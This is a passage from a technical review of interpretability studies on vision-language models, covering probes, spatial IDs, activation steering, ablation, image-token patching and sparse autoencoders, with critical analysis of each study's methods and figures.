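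Theodoridis and colleagues call a concept explicitly encoded if a probe can read it from the overall average, and implicitly encoded if a probe needs the separate averages. By this test, the encoders represented the lit indicator only implicitly. Probes on the overall average scored close to chance, while probes on the separate averages at 5 metres reached a chance-adjusted accuracy of about 85 per cent in Ovis2.5 and 73 per cent in Qwen3-VL-2B.

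The indicator became explicit in the middle layers of the backbone, where adjusted accuracy rose from roughly 10 to 90 per cent within one or two layers. The side of the road on which a pedestrian was walking followed a similar pattern, but it was already explicit to some extent in the encoder.

Orientation showed no such rise. Even at 5 metres, last-token probes classified a pedestrian as walking left or right with only 60.5 to 66.7 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. They were more accurate on the direction of a bicycle (75.0 to 87.0 per cent), possibly because a bicycle is larger. At 20 metres and beyond, encoder probes could hardly detect the bicycle's direction either, even with separate averages.

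The sudden rise for the indicator suggests that the backbone moves information about location from the arrangement of the image tokens into the text. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced this step by giving a model the same question about a photograph and its mirror image, then replacing some activations from one run with those from the other. Replacing the activations of the image tokens reversed the answer only in early layers, while replacing those of the text tokens reversed it only in later ones. In a narrow band of middle layers, replacing the activations at the words for the two objects was enough to reverse the answer.

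To find the form of this information, they pasted objects into a grid of 4 by 4 positions on various backgrounds. Let $h_o(i,j)$ be the activation at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $\bar h_o$ the average over all 16 cells. The "spatial ID" of a cell is

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left[h_o(i,j) - \bar h_o\right].$$

Subtracting $\bar h_o$ removes what is specific to the word, and averaging over $N$ objects leaves what they share at that location. If the formula captures how the model stores location, the same vector should mean "top left" for both a bottle and a dog. Kang and colleagues plotted the 16 vectors along a horizontal and a vertical direction, and the vectors formed an approximate grid.

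They then tested the vectors on real photographs in 11 VLMs. They added the spatial ID most likely to reverse the model's answer at an object's word and subtracted the opposite ID. They counted a reversal when the correct word and its opposite, such as "left" and "right", swapped order in probability. The median reversal rate was about 64 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for random vectors of the same length.

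The difference is good evidence that the models use these directions. But each added vector was five times as long as the activation it modified, which helps explain why even random vectors reversed so many answers. The test also compares only two words, so it doesn't show that the model would have given either as its answer.

Spatial IDs may also help the model match colours to objects. Averaging the image tokens can lose this pairing. Kang and colleagues compared photographs in which two objects stayed in place but swapped colours. Replacing the activations at the colour words in middle layers changed the model's answer, while replacing those at other words had much less effect. They infer that the activation at a colour word encodes where the model finds that colour, and that the model then matches this location to the object's location.

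Depth fits this scheme poorly, because in LLaVA-1.5-7B the vectors that changed answers about "above" and "below" also changed answers about "in front" and "behind". The model apparently uses nearly the same direction to represent height in the picture and distance from the camera.

### Failures of encoding and failures of use

Theodoridis and colleagues use their probes to sort the models' errors into two types. In a "perceptual failure", both the probe and the model are wrong, which suggests that the information isn't linearly encoded at the end of the network. In a "cognitive failure", the probe is right but the model is wrong. The table shows InternVL3.5-2B's accuracy with the object 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the side of the road.

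| Concept | Probe on encoder average | Probe on last token | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 98.1 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| Number of barrels | 73.8 | 96.1 | 74.2 |
| Truck's lit indicator | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 72.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Bicycle's direction | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50.0 |

The failure on the pedestrian's direction is perceptual, while the failure on the indicator is a striking example of a cognitive one. Information about the indicator reaches the position where the model begins its answer, as it does for the flower classes in LLaVA-1.5.

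However, a model that answered "left" every time would also score exactly 50.0. The image could still raise the probability of "right" without making it the top answer. Comparing that probability between the two images of a pair would show whether the indicator has no effect on the model's output or is outweighed by a strong bias toward one word.

Theodoridis and colleagues found signs of a related problem, in which close variants of an answer, such as "tw" for "two", can take probability away from the expected word. They trained a small classifier on the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, and in many cases it nearly closed the gap by using these variants. In other cases it found nothing useful, so the variants explain only part of the gap.

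Steering with the probes' directions gives some evidence that the models can use them. Steering the presence of a pedestrian or barrel changed at least 94 per cent of the descriptions as intended in every model. Steering one pedestrian into two worked in 73.9 to 97.9 per cent of cases in five of the six models, but in only 3 of 38 cases in DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving. Steering orientation didn't work. The success rates are somewhat generous, because a case counted as a success if any of five steering strengths worked, and the study didn't compare the results with steering in random directions.

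Kang and colleagues looked for the source of location errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. In both models, wrong answers tended to come with wrong spatial IDs at the object words, so the later layers mostly followed the location they received. Adding the correct spatial IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4 per cent, which they take as a sign that its image encoder supplies poor locations. But adding the correct location gives the model the answer, so it would probably improve accuracy whatever had caused the error. The same correction also had little effect in LLaVA's middle layers, which is puzzling because steering should work best there.

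### Comparing the concepts

The table shows results from the three main studies. For colour and the other attributes, the first figure is for the trained probe and the second is for DaP. For the driving scenes, the first figure is for the encoder average and the second is for the last token.

| Concept | Model | Readout position | Result (per cent) | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | Qwen3-VL-4B | Image tokens entering the backbone | 86.8 / 78.7 | 16 per class |
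| Activity | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same | 80.3 / 84.9 | 16 per class |
| Material | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same | 63.6 / 78.9 | 16 per class |
| Colour | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same | 55.0 / 72.5 | 16 per class |
| Shape | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same | 51.9 / 65.5 | 16 per class |
| Pedestrian present | Qwen3-VL-2B | Encoder / last token | 99.8 / 95.7 | 400 per class |
| Number of pedestrians | Qwen3-VL-2B | Same | 74.4 / 88.2 | 400 per class |
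| Truck's lit indicator | Qwen3-VL-2B | Same | 52.8 / 99.9 | 400 per class |
| Pedestrian's direction | Qwen3-VL-2B | Same | 58.0 / 60.5 | 400 per class |
| Bicycle's direction | Qwen3-VL-2B | Same | 80.1 / 75.0 | 400 per class |
| Object's location | 11 VLMs | Object words, middle layers | About 64 of answers reversed | 86,400 synthetic images |

The location result can't be ranked against the others because it measures the effect of an edit, not a probe's accuracy. The accuracies of 99.8 per cent for presence and 55.0 per cent for colour don't mean that presence is easier to decode, because the presence probe had 25 times as many examples per class, two possible answers instead of four, and image pairs that differed only in presence.

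Even among the five rows for Qwen3-VL-4B, the tests differ in difficulty. Always giving the model's most common answer would match the model's actual answer for 62.6 per cent of objects in the naming test but only 25.9 per cent in the colour test. The safest comparisons are therefore within a row, between two readouts of the same concept on the same images.

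## Changing the answer by editing activations

A probe can read a class from a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are both 1 for a hen and 0 for a pizza, but later layers use only the first. A probe that relies only on the second will classify every photograph correctly, but changing that number won't change the model's answer. To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

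### Steering one class towards another

Rajaram and colleagues did this in LLaVA-NeXT 7B with randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet classes. For each class, they pooled the image tokens of sample photographs at one layer, as they had for the probes, and averaged the results. Subtracting one class average from the other gives a mean-difference direction. To steer a hen towards "pizza", one adds this vector at every image token of that layer:

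$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + \alpha\left(\mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{pizza}} - \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{hen}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is a class's average activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit moves the average hen activation to the average pizza activation. This is crude for individual tokens because it shifts a patch of dry leaves in the same way as a patch of feathers.

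Without steering, the model described one photograph as a chicken with brown plumage on ground covered with leaves. With moderate steering, it described a roast chicken on a bed of dried leaves or herbs, and with stronger steering, a sliced pizza on what looked like a wooden table. For a photograph of hay bales on a farm, steering towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. The subject changed but the outdoor setting remained, so the edit did not replace the whole scene.

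A class average can contain more than the object, as another example shows. With a photograph of a basketball player, steering towards "lemon" first made the model describe a person holding something yellow, possibly a lemon or a grapefruit. At the highest strength, the model described a person in a bright yellow top and mentioned no fruit. Lemon photographs differ from others in colour as well as in object, and a mean difference includes both.

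### Scoring the steered answers

To test the edits systematically, Rajaram and colleagues asked the model nine questions about each image. Some were general, such as what the image showed or how to explain it to a child, and three named one or both of the classes. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then rated each answer for coherence and for movement towards the target class. An empty answer would get the lowest score for coherence and a neutral score for movement. Since a strong edit can garble the text, the researchers tried several strengths and compared the best combinations of the two scores.

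By this measure, the mean-difference directions worked far better than random ones, while directions derived from the class names did no better than random. The main text reports 50 pairs of classes and the appendix reports 200, with no explanation for the difference. Either number is enough to show that the effect isn't limited to pizza. But two random ImageNet classes usually look very different, so the test provides little evidence about whether steering would work between similar classes, such as a Norwich terrier and another terrier.

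Rajaram and colleagues also checked the judge against crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For coherence, they sampled 600 answers, 100 of them unsteered, and showed workers pairs of answers to the same question. Ten workers per pair chose the better-written answer. For steering, workers matched an answer to one of four classes, which were the target, the original and two distractors. Both sets of choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores. Workers did not assess whether the answers were true of the photograph, which matters when the researchers use coherence to infer where the model holds visual information.

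### Mean differences and probe weights

The steering directions are not the probe's weights. For two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix $S$ and mean difference $d$, the most accurate linear classifier uses the direction

$$w \propto S^{-1} d.$$

This equals the direction of $d$ only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions.

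For example, let $d = (2, 0)$, so the classes differ only in the first number, and let both numbers have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Then

$$S^{-1}d = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.6 \\ -4.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is about 39 degrees away from $d$. The second number has the same average in both classes, but it rises and falls with the noise in the first, so subtracting some of it cancels that noise. Reading along $d$ would classify 84 per cent of examples correctly, and reading along $S^{-1}d$ would classify 95 per cent correctly.

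A good probe may therefore give a large weight to a feature unrelated to the class. This weight helps the probe decode the class, but steering along the probe's direction also changes the unrelated feature. If the second number represented brightness, steering would also make the model represent the picture as darker.

The probe's direction and the mean difference can't be entirely unrelated. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, credited to Nora Belrose, that any linear predictor of a concept that does better than a constant guess has a positive dot product with the mean difference. If the dot product were zero or negative, examples of the concept would score no higher on average than the others, and under the usual loss functions a constant score would do at least as well. So adding the mean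 difference always raises the score of a probe that beats a constant guess. But a positive dot product only means that the angle is below 90 degrees, and the model could be responding to a part of the mean difference that barely affects the probe's score.

Rajaram and colleagues' result is good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT responds to class directions in general, but it doesn't show that the model uses the directions their probes learned. There is reason to doubt that it uses them much, since steering with a trained probe's directions rarely changed the object's name in de Senneville and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-4B. Repeating the steering experiment with the difference between the probe's "pizza" and "hen" rows would test this in LLaVA-NeXT.

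### Why late edits have less effect

Steering worked best in the early to middle layers, and edits of the same magnitude had less effect deeper in the network. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the late layers don't use the image tokens. They tested this by setting the residual stream to zero at all image tokens of one layer and having GPT-4o-mini score the coherence of the resulting description. Zeroing an early layer was catastrophic for coherence. The damage declined steeply about halfway through the model and was negligible after layer 12 of 32. They concluded that there is a well-defined point of "information transfer", by which the necessary image information has moved to the text tokens.

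The steering result has other possible explanations. Vicuna normalises the length of the residual stream before each layer's computations, so an edit's effect depends on its size relative to the stream. A perpendicular edit of length 10 turns a vector of length 20 by 27 degrees but a vector of length 100 by only 6. Residual streams often get longer with depth, which would weaken a fixed-size edit even if the late layers used the image tokens heavily. Trying several strengths partly answers this objection, if the range included edits strong enough for the late layers. Late edits also have fewer layers in which to act, and they come after the text tokens have collected information from the original picture.

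The zeroing result is harder to interpret because the outputs were scored for coherence rather than correctness. A model that had lost the visual information from a photograph of a hen and described a dog in a park could still get full marks for coherence. Missing visual information alone also doesn't seem to explain why coherence collapses in the early layers, since Vicuna writes fluent text without an image.

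The zeros themselves may cause the collapse. In the layer after the edit, a zeroed token has a key of zero, so its raw attention score is 0, but the softmax still gives it a weight of $e^0 = 1$ before normalisation. If 20 text tokens each have a score of 5, their combined weight is about 2,968, while that of the 2,880 zeroed image tokens is 2,880. The image tokens then take nearly half of the attention but contribute nothing. The coherence curve may therefore partly show when this disruption stops mattering rather than when the model no longer depends on the image.

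### Measuring content instead of coherence

Other studies use gentler interventions and check what the answers contain. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with an average image token before the first layer. They chose this over zeroing because image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, and the average keeps them at a normal length. Each photograph contained one small target object that the model recognised in the original but not when noise covered it. The table shows the percentage of previously correct identifications that failed after the replacement.

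| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Tokens with the highest gradient-based scores (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the information about a small object therefore enters the language model at or near the object's own position. The dataset has 4,318 images, but the percentages in the first column are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 images. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed the same pattern. Because the replacement happened at the input, the experiment shows where information enters the language model but not when that information leaves the image tokens.

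Stopping later tokens from attending to the image tokens in chosen layers can help show where information is transferred between them, without changing the image tokens themselves. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked this attention from a given layer onwards and scored the model's descriptions with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong content. Scores rose sharply as the block's starting layer moved later through the middle layers, so much of the transfer happens there. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* blocked attention only to the object's tokens and found that this impaired LLaVA models in early to middle layers but had very little effect in later ones.

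*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* traced visual information into the question tokens in the lower to middle layers, and the models it studied included LLaVA-NeXT 7B itself. It measured the probability of the right answer on questions the model could answer, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. The problem with coherence doesn't affect this measure, because a shift to a fluent but wrong answer would lower that probability. The results agree with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that much of the transfer happens early.

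Other results show that LLaVA-1.5 still uses image tokens well after layer 12. Neo and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the object's image tokens and those next to them. Blocking this attention in layers 1–10 had no effect, but blocking it in layers 15–24 reduced performance on open questions to 82 per cent of its normal level, and blocking it in layers 21–31 reduced it to 89 per cent. Blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67 per cent. So the last token takes some of its information about the object directly from the image tokens, mainly in the second half of the network.

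### Swapping one image for another

Replacing an image's tokens with those of a different picture gives even stronger evidence against a complete transfer by layer 12. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, did this with celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos that LLaVA-1.5-7B could name. They ran the model on one image, replaced all its image tokens at a single layer with those from another image at the same layer, and asked the model to name the subject.

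The model named the new subject in every case when the swap came at layer 14 or earlier, then switched abruptly to the original subject for swaps at around layer 20. If the text tokens had taken over the identity by layer 12, the model should have named the original subject for any swap after that layer. The result held even when the pictures had nothing in common. A swap to the Spotify logo at layer 14 overrode a picture of LeBron James that the text tokens had been able to attend to for 13 layers. In two LLaVA-MORE models, the switch was more gradual and came at about layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and layer 24 with CLIP.

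The swap has an advantage over zeroing because the new tokens are realistic activations for that layer. But naming LeBron James may take more processing than naming a hen, so the critical layer could be earlier for ImageNet classes.

Cohen and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5's layers process the image tokens in ways that help the model recognise subjects. They froze the image tokens at an early layer's values until layer 20, while still letting the text tokens attend to them. The model recognised more subjects as the freeze began later. LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP needed less of this processing and still recognised almost half of the subjects when the freeze began at layer 0.

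When shown a picture instead of a name, the LLaVA-MORE models lost at least as much accuracy on subjects they could identify from such early image tokens as on other subjects. With CLIP, the loss was 18.2 points for the subjects identified early and 15.4 for the others. Early identification might have been expected to reduce the loss by leaving more layers for recalling facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early but doesn't reach the question tokens in time, which fits the late rise in Venhoff and colleagues' question-token probes.

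### Two routes to the answer

Zeroing suggests that the image tokens stop mattering at layer 12, while swapping shows that they can determine the answer several layers later. Both can be true if the text tokens also hold the information but the model doesn't normally rely on that copy. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

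They took two pictures that required different answers to the same question and copied activations from one run into the other. They measured the effect on the probability $P$ of the second picture's answer:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original picture}}}{P_{\text{second picture}} - P_{\text{original picture}}}$$

A value of 0 means the copied activations had no effect, and 1 means they worked as well as showing the second picture. When the question was simply what an object was, copying the image tokens worked throughout the network, but copying the text tokens didn't work at any single layer.

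They also copied the text tokens at all layers, so that the image tokens came from one picture and the text tokens carried information about the other. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the text tokens.

| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Where is the object in the picture? | 0.0 | 89.9 |

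The last token normally reads an object's identity directly from the image tokens, but it reads spatial relations from the text tokens, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' work on spatial IDs. The route taken by information about an object's position depended on the kind of picture, perhaps because photographs contain distracting objects and the model must first find the right one.

When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and copied in the text tokens from a run with the real picture, the model still identified every drawn shape and 81.9 per cent of the photographed objects. The text tokens therefore contained enough information to name the object, even though the model normally followed the image tokens. Blocking the last token from attending to the image at every layer also did not reduce accuracy on drawn shapes or photographed objects. The model apparently uses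 the text tokens when it cannot get the answer directly from the image tokens.

This makes ablation a poor guide to what a model normally does. Abhinandan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B answers as well without a direct view of the image as with one, so the direct route is unnecessary, but the model may still use it when it is available. Similarly, if LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions do stay correct under zeroing after layer 12, the text tokens hold enough information by then, but the later layers may still use the image in normal operation.

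The fallback works better in some models than in others. LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its performance when Neo and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the object, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B lost none.

The route from image to answer can also depend on whether the question lists possible answers. When Salazar and colleagues listed them, copying the text tokens began to change the model's answer about an object's identity. Half of the question types in *Cross-modal Information Flow* offer the model two options, which may help explain why that study found a route through the text while Neo and colleagues found a direct one. Rewording a question without adding options didn't change the route.

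Salazar and colleagues repeated their main tests in InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, but the table's photograph result for object identity comes from only 61 pairs. All the answers were also short, and a 200-token description could work differently. One could find the layer at which LLaVA-NeXT stops depending on image tokens by swapping them between ImageNet photographs at each layer and checking which class the description names.

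### Steering at the last token

Deng and colleagues applied mean-difference steering to a wider range of concepts and to six newer VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-OneVision families. They computed each direction from the last-token activations for 100 image pairs and added it at one layer with a strength of 1.

For entities such as cats and apples, the contrasting images were photographs with and without the object, made by an image editor. Subtracting their activations therefore cancels most of the background, unlike subtracting activations for two ImageNet classes. For styles, each image was paired with a restyled version. For emotions, the baseline was contented scenes, and for abstract concepts the contrast was between opposites, such as peace and war.

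GPT-4o judged whether the target concept appeared in the steered answer. The table averages results over the six models. "Peak success" is the success rate at the best layer. "Spread" measures how evenly an effect extends across layers. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If steering worked equally well at 7 per cent of the layers and not at all elsewhere, the spread would be about 0.07.

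| Concept | Peak success | Spread of success | Spread of logit boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.899 |
| Entity | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.932 |
| Visual style | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.965 |
| Abstract concept | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.942 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many. The last column weakens this conclusion, because it shows that logit boost was spread almost evenly across layers for all four kinds of concept. Logit boost is the factor by which the edit multiplies the target word's unnormalised probability, the exponential of its score. So a vector for "cat" raises the score of "cat" at nearly every layer, but leads the model to mention a cat at only a few. The low spread for entities may depend more on when an edit changes the text than on where the model stores the concept.

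The success rates aren't quite comparable either. To compute the emotion directions, Deng and colleagues asked the model to describe the image's emotional atmosphere, but for entities they asked only for a concise description. The emotion prompt therefore already primed the model to produce an emotional word at the last token, while the entity prompt didn't necessarily prime it to produce "cat". The judge could also count a success when the unsteered answer already contained the concept, as long as the steered answer kept it. This would favour concepts that appear in many ordinary descriptions.

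Subtracting an entity's direction made the model mention the entity much less often, especially when the edit was made in deeper layers. Yet the logit boost for the entity's name rose to between $10^6$ and $10^8$. Deng and colleagues suggest that cross-attention to the image compensates for the missing concept, but this is unlikely because these models place image tokens in the text sequence and have no separate cross-attention layers. The edit may instead have raised every word's logit. Raising them all by 16, for example, would give each word a boost of nearly 9 million without changing any probabilities.

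The main limitation for studying image tokens is that the edit is made at the last token. The model predicts its next word from that token's activation, so a vector added there may promote the word "cat" more than it represents a cat in the picture. This is most likely near the end of the network, and layer 33, close to the output, was one of the two layers where entity steering in Gemma 3 4B most often worked best. Because the edit leaves the image tokens unchanged, it can't show whether they represent the concept, whether they use the same direction for it, or at which layers the model reads it from them.

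Deng and colleagues report that their vectors change the target word's score by 78 to 98 per cent as much as a real image containing the concept would. At the last token, this is weak evidence that the vectors represent something visual, because the score depends almost linearly on the final activation. Adding the average difference there would reproduce most of the average change whatever the vector represented. A stronger test would use their pairs of edited photographs to steer the image tokens that cover the object, then check whether the model both names the object and answers questions about it as if it were there.

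## Image features found without labels

Most of the evidence so far depends on labels. A probe trained on ImageNet can detect a hen but not the unlabelled leaves under it. It also cannot show whether the model divides images the way ImageNet does, because the probe is trained to use only ImageNet's classes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from the activations alone, so it needs no labels. Researchers then work out what each direction represents by looking at which images and words activate it.

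### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations while the VLM stays frozen. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

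ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one SAE feature, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how active that feature is. The decoder therefore combines feature directions linearly, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

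The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation without its offset is $(3, 4)$. The first two directions can rebuild it with feature activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a feature activation of 5, so the penalty is smaller when only that feature is used.

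An SAE can learn a single feature for a common combination, such as a yellow taxi, even if the model represents "yellow" and "taxi" separately. A feature therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to a concept that the model represents.

As a side effect, the penalty makes active features too weak. If only one feature is active and its correct strength is $a$, the loss is lowest when its strength is $a - \lambda/2$. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active features, a design known as TopK.

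### The dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, eight for every dimension of the residual stream, but on average only about five are active at a token.

Rajaram and colleagues trained on 1.5 billion tokens from ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million captioned images. They balanced and mixed the image and text tokens. Without balancing, the image tokens would have dominated, since an image takes up far more positions than its caption.

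Five active features is very few. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses a dictionary of the same size on Qwen-VL-Chat with about 40 active features per token, and *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one on Qwen3-VL-8B with 32. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 192 for a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Mistral 7B. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows 256 out of 131,072 in LLaVA-NeXT-8B.

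With only five features, an SAE can hardly use a separate one for each of a patch's object, colour, texture, lighting and position, plus the rest of the scene. It has to combine some of these or leave some out.

### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

One way to measure what an SAE leaves out is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and let the model continue. Rajaram and colleagues did this on held-out captions and measured the "loss recovered":

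$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss in predicting the text, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. They describe their results as fairly competitive with those of SAEs for text-only models.

This score can make a reconstruction look better than it is because zeroing raises the loss so much. If zeroing raises the loss from 1 to 11 and the reconstruction raises it from 1 to 2, the loss recovered is 90 per cent even though the reconstruction has doubled the loss.

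Rajaram and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on three benchmarks of questions about images, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. Replacing all the image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing the tokens at every position, including the text, lowered it to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent responses.

They attribute the collapse to the SAEs having learned mostly from captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks consist of more complex multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, since earlier research found that an SAE's features depend heavily on its training data. But five features per token may also be too few to preserve a detailed question and its answer options. Replacing the text tokens in simple questions about the same images would help separate the two explanations.

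The small loss from replacing image tokens with reconstructions is most informative at layer 8. The same model still wrote coherent descriptions when its image tokens were zeroed after layer 12, so even a poor reconstruction at layer 20 might do little harm.

### Rebuilding a class direction

To link the dictionary to ImageNet, Rajaram and colleagues took their class-steering vectors, each the average activation for one class minus the average for another, and tried to rebuild them from a few SAE features. For a steering vector $d$, they looked for coefficients $x$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

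$$1 - \cos\big(d,\; W_{\text{dec}}(x \odot m)\big) + \lambda R(m).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the mask switches features on or off. The first two terms measure how much the rebuilt vector's direction differs from that of $d$, and $R(m)$ grows with the number of features in use. Gradient descent can't adjust an on-off switch, so they used a continuous, randomised version of the mask during the search.

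Fewer than 100 SAE features were enough to approximate a steering vector well. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, and single neurons made a worse dictionary than SAE features. Rajaram and colleagues obtained most of the original steering effect with approximations built from about 20 features. Features with positive coefficients tended to be active on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients on images of the original class.

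The SAE was not trained to separate hens from pizzas, yet a few of its features capture the difference, which suggests that class is part of the main structure of the activations. The probes are weaker evidence for this because their training rewards any combination of the 4,096 dimensions that separates the classes. The steering result also shows that the model responds to those SAE features in combination.

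But the test uses labels to define the target vector, and the search then picks the features that fit it. Someone who knows the two classes can find their difference in the dictionary, but a search without labels might not find a "hen" feature. The features for "pizza minus hen" could represent crust, tabletops, feathers and farmyards, with no feature for either class as a whole.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it should represent differences between real activations better than it represents arbitrary directions. A stronger baseline would be the difference in activations between two groups of photographs that each contain a mixture of classes.

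Lou and colleagues tested how features relate to image content without choosing features by class. They ranked the patches of ImageNet photographs by the number of active features and removed those with the fewest. With a quarter of the patches left, classification accuracy stayed close to 70 per cent, well above the accuracy after random removal. In a photograph of a dog, almost all the remaining patches showed the dog. More features are evidently active on the parts that matter for classification, but counting them doesn't identify which ones represent the class.

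The SAE features did not explain every change in the model's answers, since adversarially altered images changed hundreds of apparently unrelated features.

### Whether a feature has one meaning

Rajaram and colleagues asked expert raters to interpret randomly chosen SAE features and single neurons from the original network. The raters saw images and text that activated each one to different degrees. They described what it represented in images and, separately, in text, or marked it as uninterpretable. A feature or neuron counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched.

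Raters could make sense of most SAE features and most single neurons, though the neurons were slightly less interpretable. The share of multimodal features and neurons rose with depth. Far more neurons than SAE features were active only on text.

The samples were small, and their exact size is unclear. The appendix lists 25 SAE features and 50 neurons from five layers, "for a total of 250", but the total should be 75 if those numbers cover all five layers, or 375 if they apply to each layer. Even with 25 features per layer, a true rate of 80 per cent would usually produce a measured rate between about 64 and 96 per cent, so a slight difference between features and neurons could easily be due to chance. The rise with depth is somewhat more convincing because it appeared in both features and neurons.

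SAEs have a clearer advantage in CLIP's image encoder. Pach et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that SAEs significantly increased monosemanticity, the degree to which a unit has a single meaning. Their benchmark was based on a large user study. The difference from LLaVA-NeXT may come from the network or the rating method. A rater who finds a common theme among a neuron's examples may overlook a second meaning.

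SAE features can be less consistent on images than on text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports average monosemanticity scores of 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images for SAE features at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable. The standard SAE processes each image token separately, and in one of the paper's examples, a feature for a park bench was also active on grass.

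To reduce this, Liao and colleagues grouped nearby image tokens that attend to each other, then penalised features that were active in several groups. They measured the overlap between a feature's active tokens and its best-matching group as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap at layer 15 rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some of this gain follows from the method, because the penalty favours features that match groups formed in the same way. Monosemanticity scores, a more independent test, rose by only 2.37 per cent on average.

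A feature with one meaning can still be broader or narrower than an ImageNet class. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so that features for "truck" and "jeep" can share a higher-level feature for "vehicle". They report that this produces more coherent hierarchies than earlier SAEs in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. The SAE's design, as well as the VLM, may therefore affect whether researchers find one feature for dogs or one for each breed.

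### Labels written by another model

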